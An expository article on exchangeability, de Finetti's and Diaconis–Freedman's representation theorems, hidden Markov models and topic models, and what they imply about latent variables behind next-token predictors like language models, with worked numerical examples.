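# Markov exchangeability, partial exchangeability and the latent structure of next-token predictors

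## Next-token predictors, fixed latents and changing states

A next-token predictor is a model that gives a probability distribution over the next symbol for every sequence of symbols so far. Large language models are next-token predictors whose symbols are tokens, mostly pieces of words. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts their vocabulary at ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. A rule that forecasts coin tosses from earlier tosses is also a next-token predictor. We can ask whether any such model's probabilities are what they would be if a hidden variable, called a *latent*, had produced the sequence. The latent might be the bias of a coin, the topic of a document, or the position of the pieces in a chess game.

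Probability theory has had partial answers since the 1930s, when the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti studied *exchangeable* sequences, whose probability stays the same under every reordering. He proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence always behaves like repeated draws from a single unknown source. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman later proved a counterpart for sequences in which order matters only through the number of times each symbol follows another, a property now called Markov exchangeability. Both theorems derive a latent from probabilities that anyone can read off a predictor.

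### From next-token probabilities to a law

Multiplying a predictor's next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole sequence:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a predictor of 0s and 1s gives probability 0.5 to a 1 at the start, and 0.68 to a second 1 after a first. Then it gives the sequence 11 probability 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. Multiplying next-token probabilities in this way gives a probability distribution over whole sequences, called the predictor's *law*. Dividing the probability of 11 by the probability of an initial 1 recovers 0.68. The law and the next-token probabilities therefore determine each other, as Aboulalaâ points out, except after beginnings that have probability zero, where the division is undefined.

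The probabilities of sequences of different lengths must be consistent. For example, the probability of 11 must equal the probability of 110 plus the probability of 111. A next-token predictor always meets this condition because its next-token probabilities after any prefix add up to one.

Every single endless run of fair coin tosses has probability zero, and *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) shows that trying to add these zeros up to one leads to a paradox. The remedy is to assign probabilities to sets of sequences, where each set contains all the endless sequences that share a given beginning. Suppose a rule gives a distribution for the first symbol and, after every finite beginning, a distribution for the next one. By the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which is the starting point of *Predictive Characterization of Mixtures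 of Markov Chains* (Fortini and Petrone, 2014), exactly one law over endless sequences has those next-symbol probabilities. A predictor therefore has exactly one such law, even if its builders never thought about it, and any claim about the latents behind its predictions is a claim about that law.

Language models also have a token that ends the text, but a model with this token may still never stop. Du and colleagues describe a small model over the letters a and b that stops with probability 0.1 after an a but, once it has produced a b, can produce only further b's. It stops with probability one third and continues forever with probability two thirds. They prove that a transformer (the neural network architecture behind current language models) of fixed depth stops with probability one. The classical theorems on latents concern sequences that never stop, so they need some adjustment before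 they apply to a model that does.

### A latent that stays put

Take a drawer that holds two coins. One lands on 1 with probability 0.2, the other with probability 0.8. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses that same coin for as long as the sequence lasts. The coin's bias is a *static latent*: it takes its value once and keeps it for the whole sequence. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, train transformers on exactly this source, among others. They write the law of any such set-up as

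$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int P_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n)\,\pi(d\theta),$$

where $\theta$ labels a component (here, a coin), $P_\theta$ is the law of that component, and $\pi$ is the *mixing measure*, the probability distribution over components. A law of this form is a *mixture*. With two coins the integral is a sum of two terms, and the probability of 11 is ½ × 0.8² + ½ × 0.2² = 0.34. That is the figure from before. The predictor that gave 0.5 and then 0.68 was the two-coin mixture all along.

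The tosses of either coin are independent, and yet 0.34 is more than the 0.25 that two independent fair tosses would give. A 1 on the first toss is evidence for the 0.8 coin, and so for another 1. Bayesian statistics has names for the parts of this reasoning. The mixing measure is the *prior*. After the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, which we can shorten to $x_{1:n}$, Bayes' rule turns it into the *posterior*,

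$$\pi(\theta\mid x_{1:n})=\frac{P_\theta(x_{1:n})\,\pi(\theta)}{p(x_{1:n})},$$

and averaging the components' forecasts with these new weights gives the *posterior predictive*,

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=\sum_\theta P_\theta(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})\,\pi(\theta\mid x_{1:n}).$$

The posterior predictive is the same thing as the next-token probability of the mixture.

Suppose the tokens are 1, 1, 0. The probability that the coin in play is the 0.8 coin starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 after the first 1 and to 16/17, or about 0.94, after the second, then falls back to 0.8 after the 0. The probability that the next token is 1 goes from 0.5 to 0.68 to 0.76 and back to 0.68. The coin stays the same throughout, but the *belief state*, the probability distribution over the hidden variable given the tokens seen so far, changes. Anyone can calculate it from the law, and the term doesn't imply that a machine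 has opinions. So a change inside a predictor at every token is not, by itself, evidence that the thing it tracks is changing.

### States that move, in view or out of it

In a *Markov chain* the next symbol depends on the present symbol and on nothing earlier. A table $T$ of transition probabilities and a distribution for the first symbol fix the law:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=p(x_1)\prod_{t=2}^{n}T(x_{t-1},x_t).$$

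In a Markov chain on the symbols a and b, let a be followed by a with probability 0.9 and by b with probability 0.1, and let b be followed by each symbol with probability 0.5. If the sequence starts with a, then aab has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and aba has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so order matters even though both sequences contain the same symbols. Someone who knows these transition probabilities has nothing left to infer, because the state of the chain is the last symbol.

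If the transition table is unknown, the model again has a fixed latent. Fortini and Petrone define a mixture of Markov chains in the same way as the mixture of coins, by drawing a whole transition table once and then running the chain with it. The mixing measure is now a prior over tables. The visible state can change from step to step, while the hidden table stays fixed.

A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) puts the moving part out of sight. A hidden chain moves by fixed transition probabilities, and each symbol depends only on the hidden state of the moment. Write $\pi_1$ for the distribution of the first hidden state $s_1$, $T$ for the transitions and $E(s,x)$ for the probability that state $s$ gives symbol $x$. The law sums over all the paths the hidden chain might have taken:

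$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{s_1,\dots,s_n}\pi_1(s_1)E(s_1,x_1)\prod_{t=2}^{n}T(s_{t-1},s_t)E(s_t,x_t).$$

A lamp in another room is equally likely to start on or off. Every minute someone reports whether it is on (1) or off (0), and the report is right with probability 0.8. Between reports the lamp switches with probability 0.1.

The belief state now changes for two reasons. A report of 1 raises the probability that the lamp is on from 0.5 to 0.8, just as with the coins. But the lamp may switch before the next report, and that pulls the figure back to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write both steps as one formula. Let $\eta$ be the belief state as a row of probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of producing token $x$ and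 moving to state $j$, starting from state $i$. Then the new belief state is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator is just the probability of the token $x$. Here are the coin and the lamp on the same three tokens:

| Tokens so far | Probability of the 0.8 coin | Coin: next token is 1 | Probability that the lamp will be on at the next report | Lamp: next token is 1 |
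|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The coin and the lamp differ in the last row. Every coin toss counts equally, whenever it happened, so the 0 cancels one of the two 1s. For the lamp, the latest report counts most, and earlier reports count less the older they are.

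A belief state can contain information that the next-token probabilities don't show. Shai and colleagues give the example of a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Before seeing any tokens, a reader who knows the pattern but not the starting point gives the next token an even chance of being 0 or 1. A reader who has just seen 0, 1 gives the same probabilities, but knows the current position in the pattern and therefore that the token after next will be 0. The example also shows that learning the pattern is separate from locating a text within it, since even a reader who knows the pattern perfectly still has to work out the current position.

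### Two pictures of a document

These models correspond to two ways of thinking about text. In the first, a document comes from one of many fixed sources, such as recipes or court judgments. The source stays the same throughout, and the reader has to infer which kind it is. The second treats a document as a series of reports on a changing situation, in which someone opens a door or a piece leaves the board, so a good forecast of the next sentence depends on the current state.

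Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, describe what a perfect predictor has to retain from the text in each case. With a fixed latent, the posterior over that latent is enough. For the coins, this posterior depends only on the number of 1s and the number of tosses. With a changing hidden state, the posterior over the state that will produce the next token is enough, which for the lamp is a single number.

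Real text plausibly has both a fixed latent and a changing state. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) presents a well-known model with both. It assumes that each document draws one concept and keeps it, and that the concept sets the transition probabilities of an HMM. In the paper's example, the concept is the short biography, which stays fixed while the hidden state typically moves from name to nationality to occupation.

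The distinction between the two views is not sharp, because a fixed latent can be treated as a hidden state that never changes. If the lamp's switching probability is zero, the lamp model becomes the two coins: a lamp that is always on gives a 1 with probability 0.8, and one that is always off gives a 1 with probability 0.2. The same construction works for families of models. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) takes the set-up of Xie and colleagues, with a finite number of tasks, and combines the separate HMMs into one large HMM. Its hidden state records both the task and the place within the task, and the task part never changes. Combining the HMMs doesn't change the distribution of the observed sequence.

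### What "as if" means

A *representation theorem* shows that any law with a certain property can be written as if a latent of a certain kind had produced the sequence. De Finetti's theorem is the model for the rest. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, stresses that the prior is a conclusion of the theorem, not an assumption. The person who holds the probabilities may never have thought about a bias. Poirier follows de Finetti in calling the parameter a mathematical fiction, useful for organising forecasts of observable events.

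Some Bayesians find this underwhelming. In *Struggling with de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, on Bayesian Spectacles, the methodologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers quotes Diaconis and Brian Skyrms, who say that if your beliefs about a sequence are exchangeable, "it is just as if you were Thomas Bayes". He replies that he already had a prior and needed no theorem to give him one. That is a fair complaint from a statistician who routinely writes down priors. It applies much less to a trained neural network, because nobody wrote a prior into it and, unless we examine its internals, we have only the probabilities it assigns to sequences.

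Such a theorem shows only that a sequence behaves as if it were generated from a fixed latent variable. Suppose an urn starts with one red and one black ball, and after each draw we return the ball with another of the same colour. After $n$ draws of which $r$ were red, the next ball is red with probability $(r+1)/(n+2)$. A coin whose bias was picked uniformly between 0 and 1 has the same posterior predictive probability of heads after $r$ heads in $n$ tosses. The two processes therefore have the same law, and no sequence of outcomes, however long, could show an observer which device produced it. The theorem applies to both, even though the coin's bias is fixed and the urn's contents change with every draw.

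A representation theorem applied to a language model's law cannot show whether the network stores the latent. Similarly, Herrmann notes in *Chance is in the map not the territory* that de Finetti's theorem shows we can do without physical chances but does not rule out that they are real. Training does not settle the question either. It scores the network on the probability it gave to the tokens that came next, so two networks with the same law get the same score whatever goes on inside them. There is still a reason to expect trained predictors to come close to Bayesian ones. Feder and Urbanke note that if the training sequences come from a family of sources with a prior, no predictor that sees the same tokens has a smaller expected loss than the posterior predictive.

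Saying that a law has some latent is also uninformative, because every law has one. The latent can be the entire text, drawn at once from the law and then output token by token. Or the hidden state can be everything written so far, which turns any law into an HMM with infinitely many states. A rewriting is informative only when we restrict its parts, for instance to independent draws, Markov chains, or a finite number of hidden states.

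Under such restrictions, some laws cannot be described with certain latents. The lamp gives the sequence 110 a probability of about 0.096 and the sequence 101 about 0.082. Any mixture of coins gives these two sequences the same probability, whatever the prior, because they contain the same number of 1s, so no mixture of fixed biases can reproduce the lamp's law. The coins, however, can also be described as a lamp that never switches. By de Finetti's theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s can be described as a mixture of coins with exactly one mixing measure. Given only a predictor's next-token probabilities, which latents must every description of its law include, which are optional, and which are ruled out?

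## Exchangeable sequences and de Finetti's theorem

When a predictor's probabilities do not depend on the order of the tokens, de Finetti's theorem settles which latent its law must have. A sequence is *exchangeable* if it has the same probability under every reordering,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=p(x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(n)}),$$

for every length $n$ and every permutation $\sigma$ of the positions. Anyone can check this condition on a law without having a latent in mind. The drawer with a 0.2 coin and a 0.8 coin passes, since 110, 101 and 011 each have probability ½ × (0.8² × 0.2 + 0.2² × 0.8) = 0.08. The lamp fails, because it gives 110 a higher probability than 101.

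In an exchangeable sequence no position is special. The forty-seventh symbol has the same distribution as the first, and any two positions have the same joint distribution as any other two. Independent draws from one source are always exchangeable, because a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. Exchangeable draws need not be independent, though, as the drawer has already shown. For two equally likely coins that land heads with probability 0.75 and 0.25, *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012) gives the odds in favour of the 0.75 coin after $n$ tosses with $h$ heads:

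$$\frac{(3/4)^h(1/4)^{n-h}}{(1/4)^h(3/4)^{n-h}}=3^{2h-n}.$$

Only the excess of heads over tails matters here. Six heads in ten tosses and 501 heads in a thousand both give odds of 9 to 1, so in either case the probability of another head is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

### The theorem

By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s is a mixture of coins. There is a mixing measure $\pi$ on the numbers between 0 and 1 such that, for every $n$ and every sequence with $k$ 1s,

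$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,\pi(d\theta).$$

The mathematicians Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended the theorem in 1955 to symbols of a much more general kind. Gerstenberg, Grübel and Hagemann (2016), in *A Boundary Theory Approach to de Finetti's Theorem*, state it for symbols from any Borel space, a class that includes tokens, real numbers, sentences and whole documents. If $X_1,X_2,\dots$ is exchangeable, then for any sets $A_1,\dots,A_n$ of possible values

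$$P(X_1\in A_1,\dots,X_n\in A_n)=\int\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mu(A_i)\,\pi(d\mu).$$

Now $\mu$ ranges over all probability distributions on the symbols. As with the drawer of coins, we draw one $\mu$ from $\pi$, then draw each symbol independently from that $\mu$. With a vocabulary of fifty thousand tokens, $\mu$ is a list of fifty thousand probabilities that add up to one.

De Finetti's theorem is exact for infinite sequences but only approximate for finite ones (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *De Finetti theorem*).

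### Long-run frequencies and independence

Given that $k$ of the first $N$ symbols of an exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s are 1s, all arrangements of those 1s are equally probable. The symbols therefore behave like balls drawn one at a time without replacement from a bag of $N$ balls, $k$ of which are labelled 1.

The share of 1s therefore approaches a limit as the sequence gets longer. Suppose that $k$ of the first $n+1$ symbols are 1s. Each of these symbols is equally likely to be the most recent one, so if we remove the most recent, the expected share of 1s among the other $n$ is still $k/(n+1)$. Read backwards in time, the share has no tendency to rise or fall. This makes it a backwards martingale, and a standard theorem guarantees that it converges. Gerstenberg and colleagues use the same theorem in their proof, which follows the running counts of all the symbols. The limit can differ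 between runs. With the 0.2 coin and the 0.8 coin, it is 0.2 in half of all runs and 0.8 in the rest.

Once we know the long-run share of 1s, the draws are independent. Suppose that 60% of the balls in the bag carry a 1. The probability that the first two draws are both 1s is 6/10 × 5/9 = 0.333 with ten balls and 600/1000 × 599/999 = 0.3598 with a thousand. With independent draws it would be 0.36. Drawing without replacement from a very large bag is almost the same as drawing with replacement. For $m$ draws from $N$ balls, the two probabilities differ by at most $m^2/N$, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, and for an infinite sequence we can make $N$ as large as we like. So the latent in de Finetti's theorem is the long-run frequency $\theta$, and the mixing measure is the probability distribution of $\theta$.

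This also explains why the mixing measure is unique. A law over endless sequences gives a probability to every event about the sequence, including the event that the long-run share of 1s is below 0.3. Two different mixing measures would give different probabilities to some event of this sort, so they cannot belong to the same law. The mixing measure also affects the probabilities of short sequences, because the probability of $n$ 1s in a row is the average of $\theta^n$. For the 0.2 and 0.8 coins these averages start 0.5, 0.34, 0.26, while for a bias spread evenly between 0 and 1 they start 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The whole infinite list determines the mixing measure, but a few entries don't. For example, the list for a single fair coin also starts with 0.5.

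Mixtures in general have no such guarantee. Suppose someone takes a coin from the drawer, tosses it once, puts it back, and repeats this for every toss. The results have the same distribution as tosses of a fair coin, so nobody can recover the 0.2 and the 0.8 from them. Nguyen and Wei (2026), in *Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models*, review what statisticians can recover when the component is drawn anew for each observation, and find that uniqueness depends on conditions on the family of components. Recovery can be very slow even when those conditions hold. If the components are normal distributions with unknown centres, the best achievable error in the mixing measure shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, so halving the error from a thousand observations takes roughly a trillion. De Finetti's setting avoids the problem because one coin produces the entire sequence.

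### An urn with the law of a coin

Probabilists usually name the urn described earlier, which starts with one red and one black ball and gains a ball of the drawn colour after every draw, after the mathematician George Pólya. Its contents depend on everything that has happened so far, so it isn't obvious that order is irrelevant. For red, red, black, the chances are 1 in 2, then 2 in 3, then 1 in 4. For red, black, red they are 1 in 2, then 1 in 3, then 2 in 4:

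$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac14=\frac1{12},\qquad \frac12\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac24=\frac1{12}.$$

The two products have the same denominators because the urn always grows by one ball. They have the same numerators in a different order, since the first red draw always has one red ball to find, the second has two, and so on, and the same is true of the black draws. A particular sequence with $r$ reds in $n$ draws therefore has probability

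$$\frac{r!\,(n-r)!}{(n+1)!},$$

whatever the order. The urn's draws are exchangeable, so by de Finetti's theorem there must be a coin behind them, at least on paper.

We can find the mixing measure from the long-run frequency. There are $n!/(r!(n-r)!)$ sequences with $r$ reds, and multiplying this number by the probability of each one gives $1/(n+1)$. After three draws, then, 0, 1, 2 and 3 reds are equally likely, and after a thousand draws every number from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. In the limit the share of red is uniform between 0 and 1, which is why the urn and the coin with a uniformly chosen bias have the same law. The integral confirms it:

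$$\int_0^1\theta^2(1-\theta)\,d\theta=\frac13-\frac14=\frac1{12}.$$

The probability that the urn's next draw is red is the probability of the sequence with one more red divided by the probability of the sequence so far, which is $(r+1)/(n+2)$ after $r$ reds in $n$ draws. After two reds and a black it is 3/5, while the drawer's probability of a 1 after two 1s and a 0 is 0.68. Both probabilities depend only on the counts, and they differ because the mixing measures differ.

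Every exchangeable predictor needs only the counts. The probability of the next symbol is $p(x_1,\dots,x_{n+1})$ divided by $p(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, and reordering the first $n$ symbols changes neither of these. The converse is false, which matters to anyone who wants to test a predictor. Imagine a predictor that gives a 1 probability 0.5 at the first position and 0.9 at every later position, whatever came before. Its forecasts can't depend on the order of the past, because they don't depend on the past at all. But 01 has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 10 has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. An exchangeable predictor must also give the next two symbols the same probability in either order: after any past $x_{1:n}$, and for any symbols $a$ and $b$,

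$$p(a\mid x_{1:n})\,p(b\mid x_{1:n},a)=p(b\mid x_{1:n})\,p(a\mid x_{1:n},b).$$

This condition and order-free forecasts together imply exchangeability, because we can turn any ordering into any other by swapping neighbours. The displayed condition keeps the probability of each swapped pair the same, and order-free forecasts do the same for everything after it. *Deep de Finetti* (Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, 2023), a study of whether language models encode topics, describes exchangeability in its introduction by order-free forecasts alone, but its later formal definition is complete.

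### Which units can change places

De Finetti's theorem applies to a sequence of units, and for text we have to choose the unit. If single tokens were exchangeable, "the dog bit the man" would be as probable as "the man bit the dog" or "man the the bit dog". No competent predictor of English has this property. A predictor that did would have one latent variable, a list of token probabilities fixed for the whole text.

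Treating larger units as exchangeable weakens the assumption. If whole sentences are exchangeable, word order within each sentence still matters, and the latent is a distribution over complete sentences. A collection of proverbs might come close to this, but a story would not, because the order of its events matters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sentences in a paragraph may be interchangeable if each contributes independently to the meaning. They also give the example of lists, where "apple, banana, cherry" means much the same as "banana, cherry, apple". Such exchangeability holds only within the list, so the latent applies only to that stretch of text.

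Prompts often contain worked examples, such as film reviews each followed by the label "positive" or "negative". The natural unit here is a review together with its label. If these pairs are exchangeable, the latent is a joint distribution over pairs, which always factors into a distribution over reviews and a distribution over labels given a review. Only the second factor corresponds to what people usually call the task. The task is therefore part of the latent, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a predictor to store it separately. Experiments have to test whether a real model's forecasts stay the same when the examples are reordered.

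Documents in a shuffled corpus are exchangeable because shuffling removes any information in their order. The latent variable that stays the same from document to document is the distribution they are drawn from. If 60% of the documents are recipes and 40% are court judgments, this distribution includes the 60:40 split and everything about what recipes and judgments look like. A reader who has seen a thousand documents can estimate the split to within about one and a half percentage points, but still has to work out from the opening words whether the next one is a recipe. The exchangeability of documents does not imply that each document has a latent topic. A document's topic can change from one draw to the next, and deriving a topic that stays fixed within a document would require exchangeable units inside the document.

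Many predictors start afresh with each document. Under the law of such a predictor, the documents are independent and the mixing measure puts all its weight on a single distribution. A latent then exists in the formal sense, but there is no uncertainty about it. In the extreme case where we treat an entire text as one unit, exchangeability within the text imposes no condition, and the latent is again the text itself, which is uninformative.

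### The argument behind topic models

The best-known use of exchangeability for text treats a document as a sequence of words. Search engines had long reduced documents to word counts, an approach called a bag of words. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, observed that ignoring word order means assuming that the words of a document are exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, a consistent model that ignores order must then be a mixture over a latent variable that stays fixed within each document.

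An earlier model, Thomas Hofmann's probabilistic latent semantic indexing of 1999, lacked this distribution. It gave each document a blend of topics, where a topic is a probability distribution over words. But it had blends only for the documents in the training set, and no natural way to assign a probability to a new document. With $k$ topics, $V$ words and $M$ documents, it also had $kV+kM$ parameters, a number that grew with the collection, and it overfitted badly.

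Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) supplies the missing distribution. For each document the model draws a blend $\theta$ of the $k$ topics from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists of probabilities that add up to one. For each word it then draws a topic $z$ according to $\theta$, and a word according to that topic. The probability of a document is

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\int p(\theta)\prod_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{z}p(z\mid\theta)\,p(w_n\mid z)\Big)d\theta.$$

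Suppose a cooking topic gives "salt" probability 0.02 and "acid" probability 0.001, while a chemistry topic gives them 0.01 and 0.02. In a document that is three quarters cooking and one quarter chemistry, each word is "salt" with probability 0.0175 and "acid" with probability 0.00575. Given these proportions, the words are independent draws from the averaged distribution.

De Finetti's theorem accounts for only part of this model. It yields the averaged distribution over words, with the values 0.0175 and 0.00575, and a mixing measure over such distributions. The model also requires every one of these distributions to be a blend of the same $k$ topics, which makes it small enough to fit. Unlike the mixing measure, the topics are not unique. If we replaced them with a larger set of topics whose blends include all the old ones, and chose the distribution over blends to match, the law of the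 documents would be the same. The Dirichlet is also a choice made for convenience. In a footnote, Blei and colleagues disclaim any "epistemological claims" about the topics beyond their use in representing probability distributions.

LDA did well on tasks for which people used word counts. On two text collections it predicted held-out documents better than a single word distribution, a mixture with one topic per document, and Hofmann's model. On 8,000 news articles with a vocabulary of 15,818 words, Blei and colleagues replaced each article's word counts with 50 numbers from LDA, and a classifier that sorted the articles by subject lost little accuracy and in most cases gained some. Both classifiers ignored word order, so the comparison shows that a short summary of the counts can identify an article's subject, but it does not measure what the counts leave out.

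Exchangeability ignores word order, which carries meaning. LDA gives a sentence and its scrambled version the same probability, so it cannot write sentences or distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Blei and colleagues call exchangeability "a major simplifying assumption" and justify it mainly by the efficient computation it allows. The usual defence is that the assumption is meant only for modelling topic. A reader of a shuffled court judgment can't tell who won but can easily distinguish it from a recipe. Zhang and colleagues rely on this defence when they look for topic mixtures inside language models, and they acknowledge that de Finetti's theorem does not strictly apply to natural text.

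Griffiths, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Integrating Topics and Syntax*, combine a hidden Markov model with a topic model. The hidden Markov model handles word order by moving through word classes, such as prepositions and pronouns. When it reaches one particular class, the topic model picks the word, using a blend of topics that stays fixed for the document. The composite fitted both collections they used better than LDA or a hidden Markov model alone. LDA came second on the 500 documents of the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English, and the hidden Markov model came second on about 38,000 documents that included the Brown corpus. The researchers estimated the fit by a method that can be unstable, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

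The composite also separated topic words from the rest. LDA alone had to account for every word, so "the" and "of" filled its topics, while the composite assigned those words to the word classes. Which words the composite treated as topic words depended on how their use varied between documents in the corpus. In 1,713 papers from a machine-learning conference, it treated "model", "algorithm" and "network" as part of the syntax, because nearly all the papers use them in the same way.

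A law can have a static topic without meeting the condition of de Finetti's theorem, since a document from the composite has a fixed blend of topics although its words are not exchangeable. For exchangeable sequences, the theorem gives both long-run frequencies and independence of the draws once we know those frequencies. Other sequences can have the frequencies without the independence. In the earlier Markov chain, where a follows a with probability 0.9 and each symbol follows b with probability 0.5, five sixths of the symbols are a's in the long run, whichever symbol comes first. The symbols are still not independent given this share, because the chain gives aab a higher probability than aba. The defence of topic models needs only stable frequencies that differ from one document to another, and text can have those. That defence does not show that the frequencies are all a predictor needs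 to know, and for text with grammar they are not.

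## Markov exchangeability and mixtures of Markov chains

Markov exchangeability is a weaker symmetry than exchangeability and takes some account of word order. A law is *Markov exchangeable* if it gives equal probability to any two sequences with the same first symbol and the same count of each transition, where a transition is an ordered pair of neighbouring symbols. Markov chains with a known transition table have this property, because the probability of a sequence depends only on its first symbol and its transition counts. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, turned the property into an assumption one can make about a sequence of unknown origin.

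The strings 00101 and 01001 both start with 0 and pass from 0 to 0 once, from 0 to 1 twice and from 1 to 0 once. A Markov exchangeable law must therefore give them the same probability. No other string has this start and these counts. The law may give a different probability to 00011, which has the same number of 0s and 1s but passes from 0 to 0 twice. The first symbol and the transition counts also determine the length of a string, its last symbol and the number of times each symbol occurs. Every exchangeable law is therefore Markov exchangeable, but a Markov exchangeable law need not be exchangeable.

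Markov exchangeability requires a predictor to give the same probability to "the key to the cabinets is on the table" and "the cabinets is on the key to the table", because they have the same first word and the same pairs of neighbouring words, including "cabinets is". A good predictor of English gives the first, grammatical sentence a much higher probability, so it is not Markov exchangeable word by word.

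### Predicting from transition counts

Suppose a Markov chain produces 0s and 1s and nobody knows its transition table. Let $\theta_0$ be the probability that 0 follows 0, and $\theta_1$ the probability that 0 follows 1. Given a first symbol of 0, both strings have probability $\theta_0(1-\theta_0)^2\theta_1$. If the prior makes $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of either string, given its first symbol, is

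$$\int_0^1\theta_0(1-\theta_0)^2\,d\theta_0\int_0^1\theta_1\,d\theta_1=\frac1{12}\cdot\frac12=\frac1{24}.$$

A predictor can reach the same figure by counting. With a uniform prior, each row of the table behaves like the urn from the previous section, which starts with one ball of each colour. Let $T_{ij}$ be the number of transitions from $i$ to $j$ so far, and $T_i$ the number of transitions out of $i$. When the latest symbol is $i$, the probability that $j$ comes next is

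$$\frac{T_{ij}+1}{T_i+2}.$$

For 00101, the probabilities of the four steps are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/4. For 01001 they are 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 2/4. Both products are 1/24.

After 00101 the latest symbol is 1, and the only earlier transition out of 1 went to 0, so the rule gives 0 a probability of 2/3. The single urn ignores order and uses only the counts, three 0s and two 1s, which give 4/7. Spanò and Muliere (2006) describe the transition-based predictor as a traveller among islands who remembers, on each island, only the departures made from there, and tends to repeat them.

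Fortini and Petrone study a more general form of the rule,

$$p(j\mid x_{1:n})=\frac{\alpha_i\,q_i(j)+T_{ij}}{\alpha_i+T_i}\qquad\text{when }x_n=i.$$

Here $q_i(j)$ is an initial guess at the probability that $j$ follows $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that guess, measured in observations. Suppose we guess that "the" follows "of" with probability 0.05 and give the guess the weight of ten observations. If "of" has occurred ten times in a text and "the" followed it six times, the probability of "the" after the next "of" is (0.5 + 6)/20 = 0.325. With a finite vocabulary, this rule corresponds to independent Dirichlet priors on the rows of the table.

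The rule also follows from a simple assumption about predictions. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) traces the idea to the logician W. E. Johnson. His postulate for exchangeable sequences with more than two symbols is that the probability of a symbol may depend only on how often that symbol has occurred and on the length of the sequence. If every finite sequence has positive probability and the symbols are not independent, the prior must be a Dirichlet distribution. Sandy Zabell extended this result to Markov exchangeable sequences, where the probability that $j$ follows $i$ may depend only on $T_{ij}$ and $T_i$. The postulate is restrictive, since seeing "Monday" after "on" cannot make "Tuesday" more likely relative to "table" after the next "on".

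### The Diaconis–Freedman theorem

A process is *recurrent* if it is certain to return to its starting state infinitely often. Diaconis and Freedman proved that a recurrent process is a mixture of Markov chains if and only if it is Markov exchangeable. For a process that starts at $x_0$, a mixture of Markov chains has the form

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_{t-1},x_t)\,\mu(dP),$$

where $P$ is a transition table and $\mu$ is the mixing measure over tables. One direction is immediate. Given the table, the product depends only on the transition counts, and averaging over tables does not change that. The other direction is harder, because it has to produce a table from a symmetry.

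In the proof, we cut the sequence at every return to the starting symbol. The sequence 0010110… splits into the blocks 0, 01 and 011, and then a new block begins. Each block starts with 0 and is followed by 0, so we can swap two blocks without changing any transition count. Swapping the last two gives 0011010…, which has the same first symbol and the same six transitions. By Markov exchangeability, the two sequences have the same probability, so the blocks are exchangeable. Recurrence guarantees infinitely many blocks. De Finetti's theorem, applied to the blocks, then gives a hidden distribution over blocks, and given this distribution the blocks are independent.

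Independent blocks are not enough to make a Markov chain. Suppose each block is 01 or 0111 with equal probability. Then 0101110 can occur, but 0110110 cannot, even though it has the same first symbol and the same transition counts. Markov exchangeability, which carries over to the components of the mixture, rules out this source. With two symbols we can see exactly what it leaves. Let $w_k$ be the probability of a block with $k$ 1s. Moving a single 1 from one run of 1s to another keeps the transition counts as long as neither run disappears, so

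$$w_a\,w_b=w_{a+1}\,w_{b-1}\qquad\text{for }a\ge1,\ b\ge2.$$

The ratio $w_{a+1}/w_a$ must therefore be the same for every $a\ge1$. Each additional 1 multiplies the probability of a run by the same factor, the probability that 1 follows 1, so the source is a Markov chain. Diaconis and Freedman proved the corresponding result for any countable set of symbols.

The latent variable is a transition table. In an infinite sequence, for each symbol $i$ that occurs, the fraction of transitions from $i$ that go to $j$ converges to the table's entry for $i$ and $j$. The mixing measure is the probability distribution of these limits. If the sequence is exchangeable, all rows of the table are the same, and the result reduces to de Finetti's theorem.

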